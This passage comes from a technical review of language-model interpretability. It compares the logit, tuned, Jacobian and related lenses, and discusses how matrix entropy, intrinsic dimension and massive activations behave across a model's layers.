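The model's own weights stay fixed. For each layer, training looks for the map that brings $q_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p$:

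$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}\right].$$

The tuned lens thus predicts the model's final output from an intermediate state. It had far less bias than the logit lens, and its next-token predictions were more accurate across the models Belrose and colleagues tested.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It rests on the effect of small changes. If we add a small vector $\delta$ to the state $h_\ell^t$, the final state at a position $t'$ changes by about $\frac{\partial h_L^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^t}\,\delta$. This matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, differs from text to text. The researchers averaged it over one thousand texts of 128 tokens each, over all positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

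$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_L^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^t}\right], \qquad \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell^t)\right).$$

The Jacobian lens's top tokens are those that the state would make the model more likely to output in an average context, either immediately or later in the text. For example, in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but likely to come a little later. The Jacobian lens can therefore show "basketball" at "Jordan", whereas a lens for the next token is unlikely to.

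If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They also note that the published code differs from the formula in two ways. It sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, which gives more weight to positions early in a text, and it skips the first 16 positions, where hidden states are atypical.

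### One prompt with an unspoken step

To complete "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a model can first identify Mars and then recall that Mars is red. The word "Mars" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on a prompt with this intermediate step and this answer. These were the top tokens, with depth as a percentage of the way through the model:

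| Lens | About 38 to 58 percent | Above 58 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" | "red" |
| Jacobian lens | "color" | "Mars", then "red" |

The Jacobian lens detects "color" in the earlier range of layers, but the logit lens doesn't, probably because those layers encode the concept along a direction that the unembedding doesn't map to the word.

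The tuned lens shows the right answer from 38 percent onwards, but the model may not have computed it by then. The researchers' explanation is that early states reveal what kind of token the answer will be, and the lens fills in the most likely token of that kind. "Mars" appears in the lens's list at some layers, but below "red". On a prompt that ends in the middle of a rhyming couplet, the tuned lens shows only whitespace, because a line break comes next.

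Testing whether the model has "red" at 38 percent of its depth requires interventions. In two-step prompts like this one, the researchers swapped the direction for the intermediate concept with the direction for another concept, and in other runs they swapped the direction for the answer. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has the answer. The directions came from the Jacobian lens, so this is not an independent check on that lens.

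### Why an average derivative differs from a regression

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the later layers with a linear map (plus a constant, in the tuned lens). Their predictions can still differ because the tuned lens is fitted by regression, which captures everything that tends to follow from a state, while the Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which captures only the effect of changing the state slightly.

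Suppose one coordinate $x$ of the hidden state is 1 when a text is about Mars and 0 otherwise, and both cases are equally common. The later layers copy $x$ to the score for "Mars" and, through a steep switch, add 1 to the score for "red" once $x$ exceeds 0.5. Both scores rise by 1 when $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so a regression on such texts assigns "Mars" and "red" to the state equally. The derivative of the "Mars" score is 1 everywhere, but the derivative of the "red" score is practically 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, because a small change at either value doesn't move $x$ across 0.5. The average derivative therefore assigns only "Mars" to the state, and "red" appears once the later layers have added it.

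The contrast depends on how the values of $x$ are distributed. If $x$ followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (both 0.5), many values would lie close to the switch. The regression slope and the average derivative for "red" would then be equal, at about 0.80.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that this is a general rule. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and later final states that follow from an intermediate state $h$, and $J_f$ its Jacobian. If $h$ is normally distributed, then

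$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression. For other distributions, the regression slope exceeds the average Jacobian by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(h)-\mathbb{E}f(h)\right)r(h)^\top\right],$$

where $r(h)$ measures how far the distribution departs from a normal one near $h$. A further error remains even with the best slope, because no linear map can reproduce a curved function. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output, which may be why the Jacobian lens works poorly early on.

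This explains only part of the disagreement on the Mars prompt. The regression in the theorem predicts an average over later final states, while the tuned lens learns to match only the next-token distribution. The theorem also treats those final states as a function of a single intermediate state, but attention makes them depend on other positions too.

### How far the readings diverge

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens across the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, any two of the lenses rarely agree on the top token. Between about 38 and 58 percent of depth, the Jacobian lens's token directions turn towards those of the logit lens, and their cosine similarity rises from near 0 to about 0.7, but the top tokens still seldom match. From about 62 percent, these two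 lenses increasingly agree, while the tuned lens still differs from both. In the last few layers, all three converge on the next token.

The best lens depends on the test. The tuned lens comes closest to the model's final distribution at every depth, followed through most of the model by the logit lens and then the Jacobian lens. But the Jacobian lens was the most reliable at finding unspoken intermediate concepts among the top tokens on six kinds of prompt, including two-step questions, mental arithmetic and rhymes. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the six. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing in two sets of prompts where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

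Much of the Jacobian lens's lead comes from counting effects on later tokens. A version restricted to effects at the same position found intermediate concepts only slightly more often than the logit lens did. The comparison with the tuned lens is also somewhat uneven, because the tuned lens is trained to find what the model is about to output, while the test scores each lens on finding other concepts.

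The intervention results do not have this problem. On two-step questions, deleting the direction that the Jacobian lens found for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as deleting the direction found by either of the other lenses. The Jacobian lens's direction was therefore closer to the one the model uses.

Lombardo and colleagues report the widest gap between a trained lens and the logit lens. They trained tuned lenses on 226 million tokens for models including the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. In both, the trained lens ranked the model's final top token first, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000, at about 20 percent of positions after layer 1. The logit lens almost never did so until the last part of the model. They conclude that information about the prediction is present from the earliest layers, in directions that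 the unembedding cannot read.

### Whether a trained lens adds knowledge of its own

A matrix fitted to millions of tokens could reach 20 percent just by learning which token tends to follow another. After layer 1, the hidden state mostly identifies the current token, and some tokens have a predictable successor, such as "States" after "United". The 20 percent would then measure how often the current token is enough for a good guess, and would show little about what the model has computed by layer 1.

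Belrose and colleagues address the general worry that a trained lens learns the task by itself. Ordinary probes train on correct answers, so they can learn things that the model hasn't. The tuned lens trains on the model's own output, so its training doesn't push it to learn more than the model has. This argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out a lens that anticipates the later layers. The full model has learned that "States" often follows "United", so the training objective rewards the lens for producing "States" at layer 1, whether or not layer 1 has contributed to that prediction.

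Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens's output and deleted them from the model's hidden states. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the lens is unlikely to be relying on irrelevant features. The test doesn't show when the model arrives at its prediction, because a direction that encodes "United" would matter to both the lens and the model long before any layer produces "States".

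In Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in early layers came from the constant $b_\ell$. When the researchers removed it in the first third of the layers, the two lenses gave almost the same distributions. Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every prompt, it improved the tuned lens's predictions in those layers without making better use of the input. It is unclear whether the same is true of the two 32-billion-parameter models.

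So for the film prompt, an early "positive" from a tuned lens would be weak evidence that the model has already judged the third review. The lens might output "positive" because a label comes next and "positive" is a common one. To check, one could replace the favourable review with a hostile one and see whether the lens's output at that layer changes to "negative". Even if it does, the state may hold only cues that let a linear map predict the label.

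The Jacobian lens avoids this kind of training because its matrix is computed from the model's derivatives rather than fitted to its predictions. Those derivatives are averaged over a set of texts, so the matrix still depends on which texts are chosen. In Anthropic's tests, restricting the texts or leaving out certain positions did not meaningfully improve on a general sample.

### Concepts without a token of their own

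All three lenses rank single tokens, so they cannot directly name a concept that takes several. For the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score of a token $w$, up to a scaling factor, as

$$\langle d_\ell(w), h_\ell\rangle, \qquad d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top\,\Gamma^\top u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding and $\Gamma$ holds the learned scales of the final normalisation. There is one direction $d_\ell(w)$ per vocabulary entry and none for anything else. In one transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only "black" and "ext". For a prompt whose unspoken intermediate was photosynthesis, the closest it came was "phot".

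*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tries to fill this gap with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages, subtracted the mean $\mu$ over the other words, and corrected for the directions in which states vary a lot anyway:

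$$t_w = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu).$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average for the word, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. On 126 two-step prompts, the Jacobian lens did well when the intermediate answer was a single token and much worse when it was longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length. In one intervention, swapping the template lens's directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German".

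The template lens needs a word list in advance and several hundred passes through the model per word. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes shows the answer too early. Both methods fit a linear map to what comes next, which supports the view that the fitting causes this problem.

A longer word list would still leave out how the concepts relate. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model represents a spider with eight legs or eight spiders. For the film prompt, a list with "film", "again" and "positive" would not show whether "positive" is the verdict on the third review or the label of the first.

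### Noise in the average derivative

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, readings from the Jacobian lens are mostly unintelligible. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether these layers hold nothing that a word could name or hold something that the lens fails to read. Averaging the lens over too few texts is unlikely to be the cause, because a lens averaged over only ten texts beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and using up to a thousand helped little more.

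Yan and colleagues suspect that averaging over all pairs of positions obscures the useful derivatives by mixing them with irrelevant ones. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total sensitivity. When they kept only the most sensitive 20 percent of pairs, their score for how often an intermediate concept appears among the top ten tokens rose from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks. Keeping only 1 percent lowered it to 16.5. On two-step questions like the Mars prompt, the 20 percent filter made almost no difference (16.6 before, 16.4 after).

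*R-lens* attributes the problem to the backward pass instead. This pass computes derivatives from the final layer back to the early ones, and errors may build up along the way. The R-lens changes a few of the rules for this computation. For example, it treats the normalisation divisor as a constant and replaces the derivative of the activation function with a simpler factor. The model's forward computation stays the same.

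The readings in the early layers then became much cleaner. At "Jordan" in the basketball prompt, "basketball" appeared at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 20. At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14. In nearly all models, deleting the R-lens direction for the intermediate answer reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than deleting the Jacobian lens direction did. The readings generally improved, except in the smallest models.

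These results show that the Jacobian lens misses some information that is present in early layers. They don't show that the models have computed their answers there. A model can associate "sushi" with Japan at layer 2 before it has used the rest of the question, so the reading may reflect only an association with that one word.

Another refinement, the J++-lens, combines cleaner derivatives with a weighted average. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts hidden states into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps in a set of labelled tasks. This reduces noise but brings back some of the dependence on training that the original lens avoids.

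Errors in a direction matter more for interventions than for readings. A slightly wrong direction for "Mars" may still put "Mars" at the top of the list, but deleting that direction leaves part of the concept in the state and removes some unrelated content. A small effect from the deletion is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, and a large effect may partly reflect damage to something else. A lens reading is best treated as a hypothesis, which gains support when another method of finding the direction leads to the same result.

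### Readings in whole sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the ranked list with a written description. The method uses two more copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, describes a hidden state in text. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the state from that text alone. Anthropic trains both copies together to make the estimate more similar to the original state. For the film prompt, a good description could state outright that the third review is favourable and that its label comes next, which no list of single tokens can do.

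A high score shows that the text carries enough information for this particular reconstructor to rebuild the state, but some statements in the text may still be false. For example, one description included a false statement that the prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Because the two copies train together, the reconstructor may learn to use invented details that correlate with certain states.

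Fixing the reconstructor in advance is one way to limit this. The "oracle lens" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a fixed reconstructor that rebuilds each hidden state only as a weighted sum of directions for short phrases. The researchers expect fewer inventions from it, but its reconstructions are considerably less accurate. On average, they account for 31 percent of the variance in the hidden states, after rescaling so that all directions count equally.

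A reader can easily catch invented details about the prompt by rereading it, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes in the descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm those themes with other methods. Describing a hidden state also takes much more compute than applying the Jacobian lens, because it requires generating hundreds of tokens instead of doing one extra matrix multiplication.

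## Entropy and dimension of hidden states across layers

A lens shows which tokens a single hidden state favours, but not how much of the available space the states fill. One version of the condensation claim is that the earlier layers squeeze the hidden states into few directions, whether or not any information about the prompt is lost. Researchers have tested this version mainly with two measures, which seem to conflict. In many models, matrix-based entropy collapses in the middle layers, while intrinsic dimension peaks at early to middle depth. Much of the collapse in entropy comes from a single token that carries little or no information about the query.

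### Matrix-based entropy

Take one prompt at one layer and stack the hidden states of its $T$ tokens into a matrix $X$, with one row per token. A singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the rows have the most squared length in total, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The squared singular value $\sigma_j^2$ is the total along direction $j$. Dividing by the overall total gives each direction's share, and the matrix-based entropy is the entropy of these shares:

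$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

The entropy is 0 if all rows lie along one line, and $\log_2 r$ if they are spread evenly over $r$ directions. For the 35 tokens of the film prompt, the maximum is about 5.1 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use.

Matrix-based entropy has the same formula as the entropy of a random variable, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about which prompt the model received. If two tokens have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the entropy is 1 bit. Stretching the first state to (10, 0) lowers it to 0.08 bits, although the stretch is reversible and the two states are no harder to tell apart. A low value can therefore mean that the tokens' states point in similar directions or that one state is much longer than the rest.

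### The valley in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured matrix-based entropy at every layer on Wikipedia text. In Pythia-410M, entropy fell steeply towards the middle of the model and then recovered. This dip was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to one billion parameters, and deepened during training. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, which reads a whole text at once instead of from left to right. It changed fairly little across the layers of Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state. Of five image transformers, only the one trained to predict image patches in sequence had a dip, so Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training on sequential prediction rather than to language.

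Skean and colleagues also tested each layer's states as embeddings, vectors that represent a whole text for tasks such as search or classification. On 32 such tasks, some intermediate layer nearly always did better than the final one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that intermediate layers keep the meaning of a text and discard noise.

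Intermediate layers produce better embeddings than the final layer even in BERT and Mamba, where entropy hardly dips, so a model can have good embeddings in its middle layers without an entropy valley. The valley is still evidence for the condensation claim if it marks the depth at which a model has distilled its input.

### How one long vector produces low entropy

In many language models, the hidden state at the first position develops a very large norm within a few layers, called a massive activation, which shrinks relative to the norms at other positions only near the last layer. The first token is often a fixed marker that the tokenizer puts before every text, but *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that in LLaMA the norm at the first position is extreme even when another token is there.

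Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at the first position depends only on the first token. If that token is a fixed marker, its state is the same for every prompt and carries 0 bits about the query. If it is an ordinary word, such as the word "sentence" that begins the film prompt, the state can at most identify that word. Even then, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the state's direction is almost the same for every input once the massive activation has formed.

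Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a state forces the entropy down. Let $x_0$ be the first token's state and $x_1,\dots,x_{T-1}$ the others, and define

$$M = \lVert x_0\rVert^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The alignment $\alpha$ is 0 if all other states are perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. The theorem says that the largest singular value satisfies

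$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

The proof uses the fact that the square of the largest singular value is the largest total squared length of the rows along any one direction. It is therefore at least their total along $x_0$. The first token contributes all of its squared length, $M$, to that total, and each other token contributes $\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$. The other tokens' contributions sum to $\alpha R$, so the square of the largest singular value is at least $M + \alpha R$.

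With the norm ratio $c = M/R$, the top direction's share is at least $p = (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$. For a given top share, the entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the remaining $r-1$ directions, which gives the bound

$$H(X) \le -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + (1-p)\log_2(r-1).$$

Suppose $c = 99$, $\alpha = 0$ and $r = 100$. Then $p = 0.99$, and the three terms are 0.014, 0.066 and 0.066. The entropy is therefore at most about 0.15 bits, compared with a maximum of 6.64 bits for 100 directions. If the prompt has 100 tokens and all hidden states except the first are equally long, a ratio of 99 means that the first state is 99 times as long as each of the others.

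The bound assumes that the other 99 tokens are as varied as possible, each pointing in its own direction. When they are all perpendicular to the first token, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(X) = \underbrace{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}_{0.081} + 0.01\cdot H(\text{other tokens}).$$

The total entropy is 0.08 bits if the states of the tokens after the first all point in the same direction (entropy 0), and 0.15 bits if they are maximally varied (entropy 6.63 bits). Variation among these tokens therefore changes the measure by less than 0.07 bits, so a value near zero can occur whether the query's states have collapsed completely or not at all.

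### Correlation and ablation

The theorem shows that a massive activation is sufficient for a valley. To test whether it is also the actual cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The entropy collapsed in the layers where the first token's state grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The change in the length of that state from each layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with the change in entropy (standard deviation 0.18 across models). LLaMA3 8B was an outlier because its first token's state is very long at almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate.

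Attention sinks appeared at about the same depth. These are heads that place much of their weight on a token with little meaning, usually the first. In the study, a head counts as a sink if the first token receives at least 30 percent of its attention on average. The share of sinks rose to nearly 100 percent in the middle layers, though the correlation with the first token's length was weaker (0.58).

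The ablation is stronger evidence. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward output at the first position. The first token's state then stayed within a factor of two of the others in size, no attention sinks formed, and the entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper's text gives these values in bits, but its plots label them as normalised entropy, which would make 0.5 half of the maximum. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several steps, and the drop in entropy disappeared only when the researchers ablated every step. In some models, the attention sinks remained without the drop.

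Skean and colleagues had earlier measured entropy at several points inside each layer, and their results fit this explanation. They found the sharp drop only in the residual stream, after the layer's output had been added. The normalised input to attention and the outputs of attention and the feed-forward part were only mildly compressed. This would be expected if one very long vector in the residual stream causes the drop, because normalisation gives all token vectors similar lengths.

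Models do, however, depend on massive activations. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), setting even the few largest to zero makes a model collapse. To test whether massive activations merely make up for having a single stream, the same study added a second, protected stream and took the model's predictions only from it, but the massive activations persisted. Still, they could be indispensable without carrying information about the input, since removing a constant that later layers rely on would also break the model.

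### The mix-compress-refine account

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used these findings to build a general account of how processing changes across layers. It has three phases, and the middle one starts when the massive activation appears and ends when it disappears.

In the first 20 percent of the layers, attention is diffuse and mixes information across many positions. In some models this phase lasts only one layer.

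From about 20 to 85 percent of depth, the massive activation keeps the entropy low and many heads attend mainly to the first token. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing to the positions they update. The sinks therefore suppress mixing between positions, but not completely, because their strength in these layers varies with the prompt. In the film prompt, a head that retrieves a label for the final colon could be active while most other heads contribute almost nothing.

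In the last 15 percent of layers, the first token's state is less than ten times as long as the states at other positions, down from more than a thousand times, because those other states have grown. In many models, attention also becomes sharply local, with heads that attend to the current or previous token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call this phase refinement and think it turns compressed content into specific predictions.

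The attention patterns support the idea that the middle layers exchange less information between positions. There is weaker support for the account's claim that in the middle phase "a few dominant directions preserve high-level context while discarding redundancies". The dominant direction is that of the first token, which cannot contain the context of the text after it. Any information the model preserves about the three film reviews must lie in the other directions, which contribute almost nothing to the entropy.

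The entropy also recovers at the end because of the hidden states' lengths, which become more equal across tokens. This could happen even if their directions stayed the same, so the recovery is not evidence that the model unpacks information, although it may be doing that too.

Accuracy by layer gives the account some independent support. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states were most accurate between 25 and 75 percent of depth, while multiple-choice accuracy under the logit lens stayed flat until 40 to 60 percent and then rose. This suggests that information about the answer is available before the model puts it in a form that the unembedding can use. The pattern could also arise because the logit lens fails to read the middle layers. Neither result depends on how many directions the states occupy.

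### Reducing the weight of the first token

The most direct test would be to delete the first row of the matrix and compute the entropy of the remaining rows. Two studies from 2026 did something similar, but rescaled the tokens instead of removing one.

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, was looking for warning signs of damage during training and first examined an undamaged Qwen3-0.6B. The data were the states of about 31,000 tokens from 256 passages, each a vector of 1,024 numbers. Wang subtracted the average state and computed the effective rank, once with the original lengths and once with every token scaled to the same length before the averaging:

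| Layer | Effective rank, original lengths | Effective rank, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | 1.06 | 308.96 |
| Last | 192.90 | 192.19 |

When the hidden states keep their original lengths, the middle layer appears to use a single direction, which holds 99.5 percent of the variance. When they are rescaled to equal length, it uses more directions than the last layer does. The first tokens are still in the rescaled data, but they make up less than one percent of the rows and no longer dominate. The apparent collapse can therefore depend almost entirely on the length of a few vectors. The comparison covers only two layers of one small model, and it pools many texts instead of treating each prompt separately.

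Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, seems to find the opposite. The study covers 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with nearly 20,000 prompt-model pairs. Eliasof subtracted the average over a prompt's tokens from each state and computed the effective rank at five depths. The lowest value was at one of the three middle depths in 99.97 percent of cases. When Eliasof also scaled each vector to length one, this share fell to 91 percent.

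The order of subtracting the average and scaling to length one matters, though. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the first token's state is 1,000 times as long as the others. The average state is then about ten times as long as an ordinary one and points in the first state's direction. Subtracting it leaves every other state pointing almost the opposite way, and scaling afterward cannot undo this. The dip may therefore still come from the first token. Wang scaled the states before subtracting the average, which avoids the problem.

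Other results in Eliasof's study also suggest that the dip has little to do with the query. The layer with the lowest effective rank stayed the same when Eliasof reworded the instructions, reordered the answer options, replaced the correct answer, or asked the model to inspect the options instead of choosing one. When placeholders replaced the real options, the compressed layers barely changed, but covariance between the options rose less in the later layers. So the content of the options affects the re-expansion much more than the compression.

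The compressed layers also retain some information about the answer options. Eliasof changed one answer option, copied only that option's hidden states at the bottleneck into the run on the original prompt, and let the model continue. The new option became the model's top choice in about one in ten examples, so the states at those positions must still have differed in a way that later layers could use.

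Eliasof also tested whether the bottleneck affects the later comparison of the options by keeping only the strongest 25 or 50 percent of the token directions at a chosen layer. This disrupted the relations between options in the final layer, but the layer where it did the most damage was within one layer of the bottleneck in only one of 12 settings. The layers around the bottleneck contribute to the comparison, but the layer with the lowest rank has no special role in it.

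### The dimension of states from many prompts

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. Points along a wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if the wire winds through a room. Researchers measure the intrinsic dimension of hidden states by collecting the states of many prompts at one position, usually the last, and estimating it from the distances between neighbours.

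If points fill a $d$-dimensional space evenly, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from one point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour lies somewhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, and the chance that it lies within $r_2/x$ of the centre is $x^{-d}$. So

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}, \qquad \hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)},$$

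where $\hat d$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points. In one dimension, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, it is only about 7 percent farther.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used a refined version of this estimate that compares more distant neighbours, because noise can distort the smallest distances. They drew samples of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, from books, Wikipedia and a large mixed collection of text, and recorded the last token's state at every layer of five models with about 7 billion parameters each.

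The dimension was in the tens at most, although each state consists of 4,096 numbers. In four of the models, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. A smaller peak followed near the end. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues reported a similar shape, an early peak followed by a valley, mainly in image and protein models but also in a preliminary test of one language model.

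The peak in dimension depends on both training and coherent text. It was absent from untrained models, and the dimension stayed low at all layers when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words. Small classifiers trained on the states at the peak did well on grammar and meaning but poorly on surface features such as sentence length. Sequences that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so the model had regrouped them.

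Cheng and colleagues say that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. However, their test measures which sequences are close together, and a model can change that without losing any information.

At the last position, the dimension grows as the state takes in the context, peaks, and then shrinks. These results do not fit a simple sequence of compression followed by expansion, in which expansion would start at a depth where the dimension is instead shrinking. The states are compact at every layer, since they vary along few coordinates compared with their width, but they are not most compact in the middle layers.

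### Why the two measures need not conflict

The entropy valley and the dimension peak overlap in depth. The same layers can be both compressed and high-dimensional because entropy is measured across the positions within one prompt, while intrinsic dimension is measured at one position across many prompts. A first token with massive activations can push every prompt's entropy close to zero while the states at the last position, the only ones used to estimate intrinsic dimension, vary along dozens of coordinates.

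Intrinsic dimension and matrix-based entropy would differ even on the same set of points. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle locates each of them. Their matrix-based entropy is 1 bit, which corresponds to two directions, because the circle doesn't fit on a straight line. Intrinsic dimension also depends only on ratios of distances between neighbours, so one distant point hardly affects it. A single very long vector, however, can determine the entropy.

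The first token can still influence entropy measured across prompts. Skean and colleagues also define a dataset entropy, which they compute by averaging each prompt's states into one vector and comparing the vectors. If every average includes a massive first-token state, the averages look alike even when the rest of the text differs.

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) estimated the linear map that best turns each layer's states into the next layer's, and counted how many of its singular values were large relative to the largest. The count dropped in the middle layers of GPT-2 and two newer models that generate text from left to right, but not in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The count describes what a layer does to its input on average, rather than how varied the states are. A layer whose map has few strong directions can still receive and pass on varied states, because the residual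 stream carries the input past the layer.

### Embeddings, looped models and narrow middles

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that weakens the link between the valley and useful content. It tests whether embeddings reflect the meaning of a text or just its wording. Each test has an original text, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. For "I would gladly see it again", the distractor could be "I would never see it again". The embeddings pass if those of the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's.

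In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, results on these tests were poor at 40 to 60 percent of depth, where entropy is lowest and starts to recover. Scores on standard classification and retrieval tasks also dipped there, and linear probes were least accurate at identifying the current token. The best embeddings came from later layers, usually the last few. This conflicts with the finding of Skean and colleagues that the best layer is often near the middle, perhaps because the studies used different models. In both studies, the final layer was often not the best.

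Part of the dip may come from averaging token states. On the paraphrase tests, the dip was clearest when Rizwan and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens, which would include a massive first token. Performance using the last token's embedding alone mostly stagnated or improved slowly. But averaging cannot explain why the current token was hard to identify, since those probes used individual states. A similar dip appeared in an embedding model whose entropy hardly changes with depth, so the dip does not require low entropy.

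Looped models send the hidden states through the same block of layers several times. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four of these models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* and found no consistent compression of the residual stream. They think the models' normalisation keeps the hidden states' norms too small for massive activations to form. Many of the models still repeated, within each loop, a pattern of mixing similar to the one that ordinary models show across their whole depth. The performance of classifiers trained on the hidden states also followed a similar pattern. So at least some of the behaviour that the mix-compress-refine account ties to the valley can occur without one.

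Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, built compression into the architecture. Their layers become narrower until about three quarters of the way through the model, where they have 30 percent of the usual width, and then widen again. With the same number of parameters, these models predicted text better than models of constant width:

| Parameters | Loss, constant width | Loss, narrow middle |
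|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 |

They also took about 3 percent less computation to train. Wu and colleagues tried 500-million-parameter models that were widest in the middle or changed width in only one direction, and none did as well. This supports the idea that the middle layers need less width than the outer ones.

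In the two-billion-parameter model of constant width, the normalised entropy of the hidden states fell close to zero partway through the layers. Its counterpart with a narrow middle had no such collapse and predicted better, so the comparison does not show that low entropy helps. The narrow layers process only part of the hidden state. The remaining numbers bypass them unchanged, and wider layers process them again later.

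Wu and colleagues also trained a version without the bypass, which discards those numbers and later fills their places with zeros. All the information about the prompt that reaches the late layers must then pass through the narrow middle. At 500 million parameters, the loss was 3.124, compared with 3.138 for constant width and 3.099 with the bypass. A language model can therefore work well with a bottleneck at every position, but it works better when some of the state can go around it.

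## Where the content of the query is held

Entropy and dimension describe only how hidden states are spread out. Interventions on single states give more direct evidence of what information the states contain and at which token position. For a factual prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they suggest that much of the information the model needs is at the token "Jordan" through the early and middle layers and reaches the last position only later.

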